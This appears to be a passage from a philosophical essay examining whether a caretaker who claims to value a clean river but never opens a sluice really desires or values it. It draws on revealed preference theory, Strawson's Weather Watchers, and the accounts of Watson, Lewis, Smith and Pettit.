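The burden of an action is as hard to observe as a belief. If the caretaker has a bad hip, a minute at the wheel may be as unpleasant for her as ten minutes of ordinary effort, in which case the ceiling rises to twenty. The calculation also assumes that she takes the option she judges best. An observer who has to infer her rationality as well as her values has a much harder problem.

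### Sen's and Hausman's objections

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacks the assumption that choices follow preferences. He discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both keep silent than if both confess. Suppose both keep silent because they accept a rule against betraying a partner. Someone who infers their preferences from their choices will conclude that each cares less about his own sentence than he does. The caretaker's inaction would be just as misleading if she stayed in because a rule forbade anyone to touch the sluice.

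The philosopher Daniel Hausman also rejects revealed preference theory, but he would describe the prisoners differently. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) argues that a preference in economics is a ranking of alternatives by everything the agent finds relevant, including moral rules. A prisoner who keeps silent because of a rule therefore prefers, overall, to keep silent. Hausman contrasts this total ranking with partial ones, such as Jill's ranking of her options by how much they would benefit her uncle.

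When the caretaker says that she values a clean river, she may be describing a partial ranking, in which opening the sluice comes first. Her total ranking, which alone determines what she does, can still put staying in first. But this defence requires something to outweigh the river in her total ranking, and for the unmoved caretaker the only candidate is a minute's effort.

Hausman's own objections concern beliefs and the range of things that people have preferences about. He borrows an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but falsely believes that it is closed. Nobody can infer their preferences, or those of the mistaken caretaker, from their choices without knowing what they believe.

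People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter prefers one candidate to another, but no single voter chooses who wins. In a game where one player moves first, her best move depends on how she ranks outcomes that only the other player will choose between. If preferences covered only the options a person chooses among, she would have no ranking of those outcomes, and economists couldn't define the game. Hausman (2000) used game theory in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* to argue that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

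This objection matters for the caretaker because she cannot choose a clean river. She can only choose between a 0.7 and a 0.2 chance of one. On the strictest version of the theory, she therefore has preferences about turning a wheel but none about the river.

Such a theory would also explain very little. If preferring to stay in is the same as choosing to stay in, then "she stayed in because she preferred to" is circular. Beck objects that an event cannot cause itself. Murray Rothbard answered a similar charge of circularity in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*. He argued that desires and ends motivate all human action, so we can assume that some desire lies behind an act and use the act to work out which. That may avoid the circularity, but we would deduce only a desire to stay in from the caretaker's mornings, and nothing about the river.

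### Thoma's defence

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) thinks that revealed preference theory can survive the objection from belief. She concedes that the theory needs a "limited mentalism", meaning that economists must consider people's beliefs when describing their options. Tony is choosing among the restaurants he thinks are open. The mistaken caretaker is choosing between staying in and turning a wheel that does nothing. Once the options are described this way, the theory can still treat preference as nothing more than choice.

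Thoma adds that a description of an agent's options should include a feature of the situation whenever the agent's belief that it is present affects what she chooses. The unmoved caretaker would choose the same way whether or not she believed that the sluice would clean the river, so nothing requires the description of her options to mention the river. An economist could model her as someone who declines to spend a minute turning a wheel.

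Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice on this account, so an observer can't tell what they are choosing by watching them. Beck has a more basic complaint. Only some of the features that a person believes her options have affect her choices, and the obvious explanation is that her motives respond to those features and not to the rest. If so, anyone who follows Thoma's rule is already relying on information about motives. This seems right as a point about explanation. It is less damaging if the economist only wants to predict what people will do, because she can find out which features matter by varying them, without a theory of why they matter.

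Thoma favours the behavioural view in large part because of its use in prediction. Some choices are habits, while others follow long deliberation. Thoma (2021) also notes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that economists have applied the same models to rats and pigeons. A theory that makes no claims about the mental causes of choice can cover all these cases, as long as the choosers respond consistently to what they believe or perceive.

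Thoma also doubts that the preferences in economic models resemble anything in people's minds. Suppose a woman drinks coffee on Monday because she likes the taste, and tea on Tuesday because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To represent her as consistent, a model has to give her preferences about coffee on a quiet day and tea before a meeting. Her actual desires are simpler, since she just likes coffee and wants to stay calm. Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) therefore recommends that economists work in two stages, first ascribing preferences only to capture the pattern of someone's choices, and then asking which mental states best explain that pattern. For the unmoved caretaker, the pattern is that she stays in. It is left to the second stage to determine whether she doesn't care about the river, or cares and is somehow not moved.

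### Preferences as mental states

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences are mental states, as real as the electrons that physicists cannot see directly. Their main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that only choices should count as evidence in economics, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory.

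Dietrich and List reply that what counts as evidence in a science can change. Better instruments have repeatedly let physicists detect things that were once purely theoretical, and economists could likewise use what people say, or measurements of their bodies and brains, as evidence. Dietrich and List also argue that a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots and pans they dig up to support theories about how people lived.

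Two caretakers might make the same choice in every possible situation, though one winces at the scum and the other doesn't. Gul and Pesendorfer hold that economics has no difference between them to describe. Dietrich and List allow that the women's minds may differ, and they count the wincing and what each woman says as evidence of how. Their view doesn't tell us how much weight to give the caretaker's word, given that what people say often differs from what they do.

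However, treating preferences as mental states does little to show that the unmoved caretaker prefers opening the sluice to staying in. For Hausman, preferences determine what people choose, given their beliefs and options. On Thoma's reading, Dietrich and List count preferences as mental states because of their role in explaining action, and a feeling about the river that never affects any choice has no such role. So the two sides disagree about what a preference is, but both would say that the caretaker lacks this one, even if she has a desire that her choices never reflect.

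Mentalism makes more difference when an observer has seen only some of a person's choices. Beck imagines watching Thoma's coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always puts coffee first fits all the observed choices, but it misdescribes the process that produces them and will mispredict her choice on the first day with a meeting. The same risk arises with a caretaker who has only ever turned down one-minute jobs. An observer who writes v = 0 has described her past choices correctly but may be wrong about what she would do if the job took 30 seconds.

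### Why one refusal cannot separate indifference from the alternatives

The ceiling also assumes that she can weigh the river against her effort. Economists usually assume that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Hausman calls this an idealisation and notes that incomplete preferences are still preferences. A person is indifferent between two options if she considers them equally good. They are incomparable for her if neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone else may not have compared them and may accept whatever happens by default.

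In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay. Anyone who infers preferences only from choices has to say that the donkey preferred starving to eating.

Economists' data make the problem worse. Quah, Nishimura and Ok (2014) observe in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that much of the theory assumes we see every option a person would choose from a given set, while studies of what consumers buy assume we see only one. If we could see every option the caretaker would choose, and these included both opening the sluice and staying in, we would know that she has no strict preference between them. But we still wouldn't know that she is indifferent, because a person who can't compare two options may also be willing to take either.

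More choices can separate these explanations. Suppose the water company fits a motor to the gate and sends the caretaker a card with two boxes, "open" and "shut". Ticking a box and handing the card to the postman takes a second or two. If she doesn't return the card, the gate stays shut, and she doesn't return it. She may want the gate shut or be indifferent. She may be unable to compare a clean river with a dry field for her brother. Or she may ignore every card that comes through the door. The company could then try three changes, one at a time:

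| Why she ignored the card | An unreturned card now opens the gate | She gets a pound for ticking "open" | A new card, about money only, pays ten pounds if returned and five if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the gate shut | Ticks "shut" | Ignores it, unless her preference is weak | Returns it |
| She is indifferent | Ignores it | Ticks "open" | Returns it |
| She cannot compare the outcomes | Ignores it | Ignores it | Returns it |
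| She follows defaults | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |

Adding a pound to one option distinguishes indifference from incomparability. If the options are equal, the pound makes that option better, but if they are incomparable, it is unlikely to settle the choice, just as it would be unlikely to settle whether to become a doctor or a violinist. The last card is included because a woman who can't compare the river with the field can still tell that ten pounds is more than five.

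Real people are less consistent than these predictions, since someone who usually follows defaults may make an exception for ten pounds. But the ceiling on v depends on which row the caretaker belongs in. If she wants the gate shut or is indifferent, a clean river is worth almost nothing to her, once any harm from opening the gate is counted. If she can't compare the outcomes, there may be no number of minutes that a clean river is worth to her. If she ignores every card, she could value the river very highly without any of her choices showing it.

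## Desire without any disposition to act

If the caretaker ignores every card, an economist has no evidence of what she wants, but a defender of the action-based theory of desire can still look for a blocked tendency to act. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson argues that desire doesn't require any such tendency. He imagines a race of creatures that want things but aren't disposed to do anything at all.

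### The Weather Watchers

The Weather Watchers are intelligent beings who live rooted to the ground across their planet. They have sensations, emotions and beliefs, they understand that there is a world in space around them, and they are deeply interested in the local weather. But they lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour, so their mental lives have no effects that anyone else could observe. Strawson adds that they are "not even disposed to behave in any way". Thoughts and images come to them, but they can't decide to think about something or call up a picture of it. They don't believe they can change the weather.

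Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker discuss the story in *Desires without Guises*, a chapter of *The Nature of Desire*, edited by Lauria and Deonna (2017). They imagine a Watcher called Wendy, who strongly favours a snow shower and is averse to rain. Suppose Wendy thinks about snow all autumn, is delighted when the first flakes fall, and downcast when they turn to rain. It is hard to describe her without saying she wants it to snow.

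If a Watcher does have desires, then it is possible to desire a thing without any tendency to act for it. Milligan reports that Strawson calls the assumption he is attacking "neobehaviourism" because he sees it as a remnant of the behaviourist approach to the mind. The attack works even if no Watchers exist. The action-based theory is about what desire is, so it should hold for every possible creature that has desires, and one coherent exception would refute it.

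Strawson also gives more familiar examples. People want many things they believe they can't influence, such as a win for the team they are watching. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, finds this part of the argument successful and endorses Strawson's warning not to generalise from "our own case". Human beings who want things are usually disposed to act, but the same may not be true of other beings.

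A defender of the action-based theory can say that Wendy does have a tendency to act, or that she doesn't really want snow, and Döring and Eker say both.

### Whether Wendy has a tendency she can never show

If Wendy could act and believed she could make it snow, she presumably would. This is the natural place to look for a tendency in her, but Strawson doesn't count it, because Wendy would first have to be turned into an agent. At most, she has a disposition to acquire a disposition. According to Milligan, Smith (1998) treated that distinction as a quibble in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*.

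Milligan replies that the distinction matters in ethics, because a man disposed to commit murder is corrupt, whereas a man who could come to be so disposed is at worst morally weak. This is a good reason to keep the two apart when acquiring the disposition would take a change of values. But Wendy's values would not have to change. She would need the ability to act and the belief that acting would bring snow. Milligan's limits exclude both changes, so on his view she has no disposition to act for the sake of snow. His point about character gives less reason to exclude these changes, since neither would make her care about anything new.

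The limit on agency also has an odd result. Milligan allows that a paralysed person keeps his dispositions, because he is still an agent. Imagine two creatures like the Watchers, except that both believe waving would bring snow. One could wave when she was young but is now paralysed, while the other has never been able to do anything. On Milligan's view, the first may be disposed to wave and the second is not, even if they feel exactly the same about snow. Yet they seem to want the same thing. Either wanting snow doesn't require the disposition, as Strawson thinks, or the second creature has it too.

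Döring and Eker argue that even Wendy has such a disposition. They hold that anyone who desires something must be disposed to do whatever she takes to be conducive to it, and they count mental acts as things a person can do. They then compare two statements about Wendy, which in slightly simplified form are:

- If Wendy thought that imagining snow would help to bring snow, and she could imagine things at will, she would imagine snow.
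- If Wendy thought that imagining rain would help to bring rain, and she could imagine things at will, she would imagine rain.

Both statements are conditionals that start from something impossible, since Wendy is by nature unable to imagine things at will. On the standard theory, from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, every such conditional is true, so we learn nothing about Wendy from either one. Döring and Eker reject this result. The first statement seems true to them and the second plainly false, and they think the difference must lie in Wendy's current psychology. They conclude that she has dispositions that cannot possibly show themselves.

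They are probably right that the two statements differ. But our only reason to think the first is true is that Wendy is so keen on snow. We could not discover her disposition first and infer the desire from it. Nor could we, even in principle, remove the obstacle to see whether she then acts, as we could by unlocking the caretaker's door. Döring and Eker can accept this, because they claim only that a disposition to act is one of the things desire requires. It is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to explain what desire is in terms of a disposition to act, because in Wendy's case the desire seems to explain the disposition.

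### Whether Wendy only wishes for snow

Although Döring and Eker credit Wendy with a disposition to act, they deny that she desires snow because she fails a second condition on desire. They hold that nobody can desire something while thinking that nothing she could do, in any possible situation, would help to bring it about. This condition is weak, since a person doesn't have to know of anything that would help, and she can be unsure whether any act she thinks of would. The locked-in caretaker meets it easily because she knows what would help, but the Watchers fail it because they know they have no influence on the weather. Döring and Eker therefore say that Wendy wishes for snow. On their view, wishes involve an inclination to act, just as desires do, but a person can wish for things she regards as out of reach.

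Taken literally, the condition has the odd consequence that one Watcher could desire snow while another, who watched the sky with the same longing, could only wish for it. Döring and Eker suggest that the Watchers might be unable even to represent themselves as acting. A Watcher like that has no thoughts about her actions, so she has never thought that they would be useless, and the condition doesn't rule out her desiring snow. It rules out desire only in a more reflective Watcher, who has realised that nothing she did would help.

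The condition also makes desires come and go with a person's beliefs. Döring and Eker point out that it implies that nobody can desire what she thinks is already the case, because nothing can help bring about what is already so. Suppose the contented caretaker's river is clean in June, dirty in July and clean again in August. By this rule, she has no desire in June that the river be clean, acquires one when the scum appears, and loses it when the water clears. Döring and Eker say likewise that someone who knows that Obama is president can't desire that he be president, but can desire that he remain president.

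This fits fairly well with how people talk, and with Pineda-Oliva's employee, who no longer wants to speak to her boss once she has done so. But it is not obvious what has come and gone. In June it is already true that the caretaker would open the sluice if she thought the river was dirty and that opening it would help. If a conditional like that is enough to give Wendy a disposition, it is enough to give the caretaker one too. The caretaker is also as fond of clean water in June as in July, and only her beliefs about the river have changed.

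This needn't count against the rule, because hope works the same way. A man on a station platform stops hoping that his train will come once he sees it pull in, but that doesn't show he was never hoping. Döring and Eker may well be right about when the word "desire" applies. But then some other state of the caretaker's lasts all summer, and we call it a desire only in July. Strawson could say that he was asking about this lasting state, and that Wendy has it.

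The condition fits less well when someone suffers a permanent loss. Suppose a man is doing everything he can to keep his gravely ill wife alive when a doctor tells him she has died. He believes he can't bring her back, so according to Döring and Eker he no longer desires that she be alive. An hour later the doctor explains that she confused two patients, and on their account his desire returns. Yet during that hour he might have said that he had never wanted anything so much. Milligan describes bereavement as wanting and needing a person back while seeing that nothing can be done. Even if we call this a wish, it is no weaker than a desire.

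### Desires that no action could serve

Someone who distrusts stories about rooted aliens can instead consider human desires that action seems unsuited to fulfil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three, citing Timothy Schroeder. A person might desire that pi be a rational number, meaning one whole number divided by another, which it isn't. She might also desire that she had never been born, or that a committee decide in her favour regardless of what she does.

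One reply is that these attitudes are wishes. That sounds right for the second example, since people say "I wish I had never been born" but would rarely say they want never to have been born. It sounds less natural for someone who doesn't know the facts about pi. Döring and Eker discuss a variant in which Pythagoras doesn't know whether pi is rational and badly wants it to be irrational. They see no reason to doubt that he would act if he came to believe, even wrongly, that some action would help. So on their view he has the disposition to act, but his attitude is still a wish because he believes nothing he does would help. Milligan would deny that he has the disposition, because he would first have to change his mind about what works.

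The committee example raises a different problem, because acting might defeat the desire. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, calls desires of this kind "self-passive" and gives the example of a parent who wants her child to pass exams without help. If desiring something always disposes a person to do what she thinks will bring it about, the parent is disposed to help, but helping would prevent what she wants. That would make the desire absurd, yet people often have such desires and seem reasonable to have them.

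Wall thinks the absurdity disappears once we look closely at what such a person wants and what the action-based theory claims. As Döring and Eker show, someone who wants a committee to choose her without her intervention will take care not to intervene. If she hears that a well-connected uncle is planning to make phone calls on her behalf, she will ask him not to. Roughley's example of a mother who wants her child to apologise without being prompted works the same way, because we can easily imagine the mother biting her tongue, or frowning at the grandmother who is about to say "What do you say?"

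So the committee is a poor example for Strawson's side. If the woman didn't care whether her uncle called, we would doubt that she wanted the committee to decide unaided, though she might still want it to choose her.

Milligan has a better example, but he first concedes that some supposed desires may not be real desires. A person who says it would be nice if the sun were shining on a certain day in the remote future may attach no value to this and see no connection between it and her life going well. Milligan calls desires like this "whimsical" and accepts that they are good candidates for pseudo-desires. He distinguishes them from desires that are merely helpless, such as the desire to have a dead person back, which can be as serious as any other desire. But grief is not the example he needs, because grieving people are usually disposed to act, even if what they do isn't meant to bring anyone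 back.

Milligan therefore looks for a serious desire with no connected tendency to act. In his example, Mr X has spent years on a theory that Torter, a strange substance detected on a distant planet, is water. His friend Mr Y has no interest in distant planets, but he wants X to be right, and not just to become famous for a clever mistake. Y knows that X is right only if Torter is water, so he wants Torter to be water for his friend's sake. Milligan says that this desire has a "borrowed seriousness", which comes from the friendship. Y can't do anything about the composition of Torter, and he has no reason to pace about or gaze at the night sky in frustration, since Torter itself doesn't matter to him.

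Y is disposed to do things for X. He would probably read a draft, and he might defend the theory at dinner, but none of this makes it more likely that Torter is water. An action-based theorist can say that Y would act if he thought he could affect what Torter is made of, as with Pythagoras, or can say that Y merely hopes X is right. The second answer is harder to accept here than it was for whimsical desires. An idle thought about the sun is easy to call a mere wish because the person who has it doesn't care, whereas Y and the man who thinks his wife has died both do. If their attitudes aren't desires, the only thing missing is a belief that the object might be attainable.

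We can fairly conclude that people can want, in a perfectly good sense of "want", things they regard as wholly beyond their influence. Whether they have no disposition to act depends on whether "he would act if he thought it would help" describes a disposition that Y has now, which the examples don't settle.

### What desire might be instead

Strawson still has to explain what makes Wendy's attitude a desire. According to Roughley, he claims that the only essential element in desire is wanting or liking something, and regards this as a tautology. His more informative proposal is that desire is bound up with pleasure and displeasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple version of such a theory, which amounts to this:

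To desire p is to have a tendency to be pleased when p seems true and displeased when p seems false.

On this theory, Wendy desires snow because she is disposed to be delighted when it seems to be snowing and disappointed when it doesn't. Y would be pleased to learn that Torter is water, and Pythagoras would be pleased by a proof that pi is irrational. Someone who desires never to have been born is a harder case, because it could hardly seem to her that she had never been born, but she may well feel displeasure at seeming to exist, so she meets the displeasure half of the definition.

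The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two reasons for Strawson's view. First, he holds that a mental state can be about something only if consciousness is involved, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely connected with desire. Second, he thinks we can conceive of creatures that are disposed to feel but not to act, and that they would seem to desire whatever would please them. He suggests that some people with neurological injuries may be like this.

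The main objection to Strawson's view is that pleasure seems to be an effect of desire. Wendy is delighted because she wanted snow and got it, and a cause must be distinct from its effect. Strawson could answer that a glass breaks because it is fragile, even though fragility is just a disposition to break. This is reasonable, but an action-based theorist can give the same answer to defend the claim that Janet goes to the shop because she desires a mango, so it gives no reason to prefer feelings to actions as the essence of desire.

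If we can imagine creatures that want things without acting, Roughley sees no reason why we can't also imagine creatures that want things without feeling. He describes the Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure but still set standards for the weather and note inwardly whether it meets them. Strawson has a "sense" that creatures without such feelings should not count as desiring anything but, according to Roughley, doesn't explain why.

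Roughley's own view follows a suggestion by the philosopher Anthony Kenny. To want p is to have an attitude that one could express by saying "Let it be the case that p." Action and pleasure are typical effects of this attitude, but neither is essential to it. People have many wants that bring no pleasure. In one of Roughley's examples, Jock takes cold showers because he thinks they are good for him, and he need not expect to enjoy them. A cleaner at your office door may say he wants to empty your bin, even if he isn't looking forward to it and didn't suffer at the thought of the bin being full.

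These examples may be less damaging than they look. Jock wants cold showers only as a means to health, and Strawson could say that the theory covers what people want for their own sake, and that their desires for the means follow from those wants. Roughley also objects that the theory makes self-knowledge puzzling. People generally know what they want without having to observe their own reactions, but they might have to discover a disposition to feel pleasure. A person may be disposed to enjoy many foods she has never heard of, and it would be strange to say that she already wants them.

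It is also doubtful that the Disaffected Watchers want anything. A clerk can record whether each month's rainfall meets a target without caring whether it does, and Roughley concedes that we might not apply the everyday word "wanting" to what the Disaffected Watchers have left. Wendy plainly cared about the snow although she never acted, but it is much less clear that a watcher who also lacks feelings still cares. This gives Strawson some support, although it rests on the kind of intuition that Roughley wants him to justify.

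Schroeder's theory requires neither action nor feeling:

An organism desires p if and only if it uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning.

Reward-based learning is an unconscious process in which an outcome that counts as a reward strengthens the connections that led to it. A rat that finds food behind a door, for example, becomes readier to try that door again. Building on a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, Schroeder holds that to desire something is to have the thought or perception of it serve as a reward in this process. Suppose that snow usually follows a certain yellowish cloud. If seeing snow strengthens Wendy's habit of attending to yellowish clouds, and seeing rain has no such effect, then snow is functioning as a reward for her and she desires it. Schroeder argues that a single structure in the brain, the reward system, drives this learning and also causes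 the actions, pleasures and patterns of attention that people associate with desire. On his view, the learning makes something a desire, and a desire could exist without those other effects.

Many people find this hard to believe, because it implies that an organism could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds, or being moved to do anything about the weather. Nobody learns the word "desire" by hearing about reward-based learning, but Schroeder can reply that nobody learns the word "gold" by hearing about atomic numbers either, and chemists still found out what gold is. This reply works only if desire is a natural kind like gold, whose underlying nature matters more than the features people use to recognise it. Even then, accepting something as a desire when it has none of the familiar signs is much harder than it was to stop counting a few lookalikes as gold.

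### What happens if Wendy gets a lever

The unmoved caretaker might cite Wendy's case as support. If a Weather Watcher can want snow without any tendency to bring it about, the caretaker can apparently want a clean river without any tendency to open a sluice.

But Wendy has an excuse for not acting. Suppose she grows an arm and can reach a lever that she knows brings snow. Pulling it would take a minute and set back nothing else she cares about. If she pulled it, we would take this to confirm that she had wanted snow all along. Suppose instead that she leaves the lever alone all winter, while it rains. Many people who were sure she wanted snow would begin to doubt it, and this second Wendy is in the same position as the unmoved caretaker.

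Döring and Eker's test separates the two women. Before the lever, Wendy would act if she thought that acting would help and she were able to. Those conditions can't hold for her, so there is room to argue about whether she would. They do hold for the caretaker, who thinks that opening the sluice would help and is able to open it, but doesn't. Unless some internal obstacle is masking her disposition to act, she lacks the disposition that Wendy may have. She also can't say that she merely wishes for a clean river, because on Döring and Eker's account wishes also involve an inclination to act, and she knows that she can influence the river.

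A defender of the action-based theory could even concede that Wendy is a counterexample and still keep most of what matters here. She could claim only that anyone who desires something, is able to act and knows of an action that would help has some tendency to take it. The Weather Watchers, Pythagoras and Y are not counterexamples to this narrower claim, which still implies that the unmoved caretaker doesn't want a clean river.

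Strawson's theory supports the caretaker's claim to want a clean river better than his example does. If desire is a disposition to feel pleasure and displeasure, then a caretaker who is glad when the water runs clear and winces at the scum wants a clean river, whatever she does about the sluice. The theory doesn't support her claim if she only has a warm feeling when she talks about the river and the scum doesn't bother her.

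The theory also changes how we measure the strength of her desire for a clean river. Measured by the effort she will make, the desire is very weak. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that each theory of desire has its own measure of strength, and on a pleasure-based theory a desire is as strong as the pleasure or displeasure it would bring. By that measure, she might want a clean river more than anyone else in the valley does. A pleasure-based theorist would then have to explain why, in her case, such strong feelings don't motivate her to act.

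## Valuing something without trying to bring it about

The caretaker said that she values a clean river, not that she wants one. Schwitzgebel thinks valuing something is nearly the same as wanting it, but other philosophers disagree. If they are right, her claim could be true even if she has no desire for a clean river.

### Watson on what people value and what moves them

Watson (1975) argues in *Free Agency* that people sometimes desire things they don't value at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face even though he sees no value in the injury, not even a small value that the drawbacks outweigh.

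Watson explains this by distinguishing two systems in a person. Her valuational system is the set of considerations she combines with her factual beliefs to judge what she should do, all things considered. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that move her to act. The two systems largely overlap, but appetites, emotions and addictions can move her regardless of what she judges best.

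Watson doesn't think the unmoved caretaker, who seems to value something that doesn't move her, is possible in the same way as the squash player, who is moved by something he doesn't value. In Watson's view, thinking a thing good already involves desiring it, so a person's values are themselves a source of motivation. If an alleged value never inclined someone to act, even in appropriate circumstances, he thinks this would disconfirm the claim that she held it.

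Watson's view allows for a weak-willed caretaker. Most mornings she puts on her boots, feels the warmth of the stove and sits down again. Her value gives her some motivation to act, but a stronger motivation stops her. The unmoved caretaker never reaches for her boots. So on Watson's view, someone can value a thing without acting on it, but not without being inclined to act.

If she doesn't value a clean river, we still need to explain why she sincerely says that she does. Watson describes a person brought up to believe that divorce is always wrong. She may still call divorce wicked, and feel guilty at the thought of it, long after she has stopped seeing any justification for her marriage. Watson denies that she values staying married. He suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends she would describe, when calm and not deceiving herself, as part of a good and defensible life.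 Perhaps the caretaker grew up in a house where everyone spoke of the river with reverence, and her words are left over from that. Then she might have no answer if someone calmly asked her why clean water matters.

The distinction also affects whether a person has a reason to do what she feels like doing. In *Desires, Whims and Values*, Hubin discusses the view that all reasons for acting come from desires, which implies that the squash player has some reason to hit his opponent. If reasons come only from what people value, he has none, but then nobody has a reason to act on a harmless whim, such as jumping over a puddle. Hubin considers a compromise in which a person has a reason to satisfy any desire that doesn't conflict with her values. The weak-willed caretaker's desire to stay by the stove would then provide no reason to stay in, because it conflicts with what the caretaker values.

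### Lewis on wanting to want

David Lewis proposed in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it. Nolan (2021) points out in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, on this view, a person can fail to desire what is good and still want to desire it. It is therefore easier for the unmoved caretaker to count as valuing a clean river on Lewis's account than on Watson's. She does so if she looks at the scum, feels no wish to do anything about it, and is sorry that she doesn't.

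The wish to care is still a desire, though, so an action-based theorist will doubt that she has it if she does nothing about her indifference.

She wouldn't be inconsistent if, say, she took a pill to make herself care instead of just opening the sluice, though that may seem odd. She wants to be someone who cares about the river, and opening the sluice wouldn't make her one.

This also shows a weakness in the proposal, because a person can want to care about rivers for reasons that have little to do with rivers. The caretaker might be lonely and want to share her neighbours' enthusiasm. Watson discusses a similar example from Harry Frankfurt, in which a man wants to crave heroin because he is curious about addiction. It would be strange to say that this man values heroin. A defender of Lewis could exclude both cases by requiring that the person want the desire for its own sake.

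Many years before Lewis's paper, Watson raised a more general objection against Frankfurt. If a person's desires conflict, a desire about those desires only adds another to the conflict. It doesn't explain why that desire should count as more her own than the others, and she may not care whether it prevails. Watson thinks Frankfurt has the order wrong. People usually first decide which action is most worth taking, and then want the desire to take it to prevail. If so, the caretaker would want to care about the river because she already judges that a clean river is worth having, and that judgement would be the better candidate for what her valuing it consists in.

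### Whether judging something good has to motivate

Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, each contributed a paper on how value relates to people's attitudes. Michael Smith's paper begins with three claims about moral judgements that are hard to hold together:

- A moral judgement expresses a belief.
- Anyone who judges that it is right to do something necessarily has some motive to do it, though other motives may be stronger.
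- Having a motive involves having a desire.

Together, these claims imply that anyone who has certain beliefs must also have certain desires. Yet belief and desire seem to be separate states, so it should be possible to have either without the other. The unmoved caretaker seems to have the belief without the desire.

Smith defends the second claim by looking at how people decide what to do. The caretaker considers her options, judges some of them desirable in certain respects, and concludes that one is the most desirable. She does this to act on the conclusion. If she could coherently think "Yes, opening the sluice is desirable, but so what?", it is hard to see how deliberating could lead her to act. An opponent might say that she also needs a general desire to do what is desirable. Smith asks how deliberation would produce that desire. If it comes from a further judgement, that it is desirable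 to do what is desirable, we can ask why that judgement should motivate her when the first one didn't.

People sometimes make such judgements and feel nothing, which is a problem for Smith. He quotes *Desiring the Bad* (1979), in which the philosopher Michael Stocker lists causes including tiredness, illness, apathy, despair and accidie, an old word for spiritual listlessness. A person in one of these states may still clearly see all the good there is to be achieved, but lack the will to pursue it.

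Smith weakens his claim to allow for these cases. In the revised version, anyone who judges an option desirable either has some motive to take it or is irrational. A listless caretaker can therefore be sincere when she says that a clean river would be good, though on Smith's view she is not fully rational.

Stocker had already rejected this diagnosis, arguing that despair and apathy are not always irrational. A widow who is apathetic in the month after the funeral, for example, doesn't seem irrational. Smith replies that her apathy may be reasonable in itself and still make her irrational when it stops her from being moved to do what she judges good. He points out that the same states also stop people from drawing ordinary inferences. An exhausted woman may know that a lit lamp means the sluice is open, see that the lamp is lit, and fail to conclude that the sluice is open, which is an error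 in reasoning even if nobody would blame her for it.

This is a good defence of the word "irrational", as long as it means only that a perfectly rational person wouldn't be in that state. But Smith has conceded that a sincere judgement can exist without any motive, which is the point that matters most to the caretaker. She still needs evidence that she is in such a state. Tiredness and depression usually affect many parts of life, so we would expect unwashed dishes and unanswered letters as well as a closed sluice. If the unmoved caretaker digs her garden, runs the village choir and is listless only about the river, she doesn't resemble the people Stocker describes. It would also help to know whether she used to open the sluice, because Stocker describes people who lose motivation gradually, and she may never have had any.

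*Guises of Despair* (Han-Pile, 2025) describes a form of despair in which people still desire a good but believe they can't obtain it, and are so torn between the desire and the belief that they can't act. A caretaker in this condition would be more like the mistaken caretaker than the unmoved one, because her trouble lies partly in what she believes. But she might be harder to help. According to Han-Pile, a despairing person's desire can lead her to overlook or distort the evidence, so showing her that the gate works might not be enough.

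Smith describes another way to judge something good and remain unmoved, taken from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Etiquette requires a person who receives a letter written in the third person to reply in the third person. A man can recognise this rule without caring about it, so we can't infer what he will do from his judgement about what etiquette requires. Foot asks why moral judgements should be different.

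Smith answers that our reasons for holding a moral belief are also reasons to be motivated by it. We can adapt this to the caretaker. If she thinks a clean river is good because children swim in it, then their swimming there is also a reason to open the sluice, and it is puzzling that she sees this and isn't moved. If she means only that people in the valley regard clean rivers as good, she is in the same position as the man with the letter. She is right about the valley's standards, but she hasn't told us that she values anything.

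Lewis resisted the idea that beliefs about what is good must come with matching desires. He translated that idea into decision theory and argued that it leads to contradictions. According to *Absolute value as belief* (2010), however, the philosopher Ruth Weintraub showed that no sensible defender of the idea would accept his translation.

### Promoting a value and honouring it

Even if valuing something has to affect what a person does, she may not have to try to bring it about. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose view Nolan describes, distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Promoting a value means bringing about outcomes that contain more of it. A person might honour a value by exemplifying it in her own life, or by not acting against it herself, whatever happens elsewhere.

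Suppose Clara values loyalty, and a friend has told her a secret. Five other people are each about to betray a friend, but if Clara reveals her friend's secret, the scandal will shock all five out of doing so. Revealing the secret would promote loyalty, because there would be one betrayal instead of five, but Clara honours loyalty by keeping the secret. An observer who assumed that valuing loyalty means minimising betrayals would wrongly conclude from her silence that she doesn't value it.

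Honouring a value needn't mean ignoring consequences. Lewis rejected consequentialism as an everyday ethic but thought consequences override other considerations when the stakes are high enough. Nolan suggests that the natural way to model this is to give each consideration a weight. If Clara counts betraying a friend herself as k times as bad as a betrayal by someone else, she will reveal the secret only when doing so prevents more than k betrayals. Someone who only promotes loyalty has a k of 1. If Clara's k is 1,000, she will keep her friends' secrets in ordinary life but might reveal one to prevent a catastrophe. No finite k is large enough to model someone who would never betray a friend.

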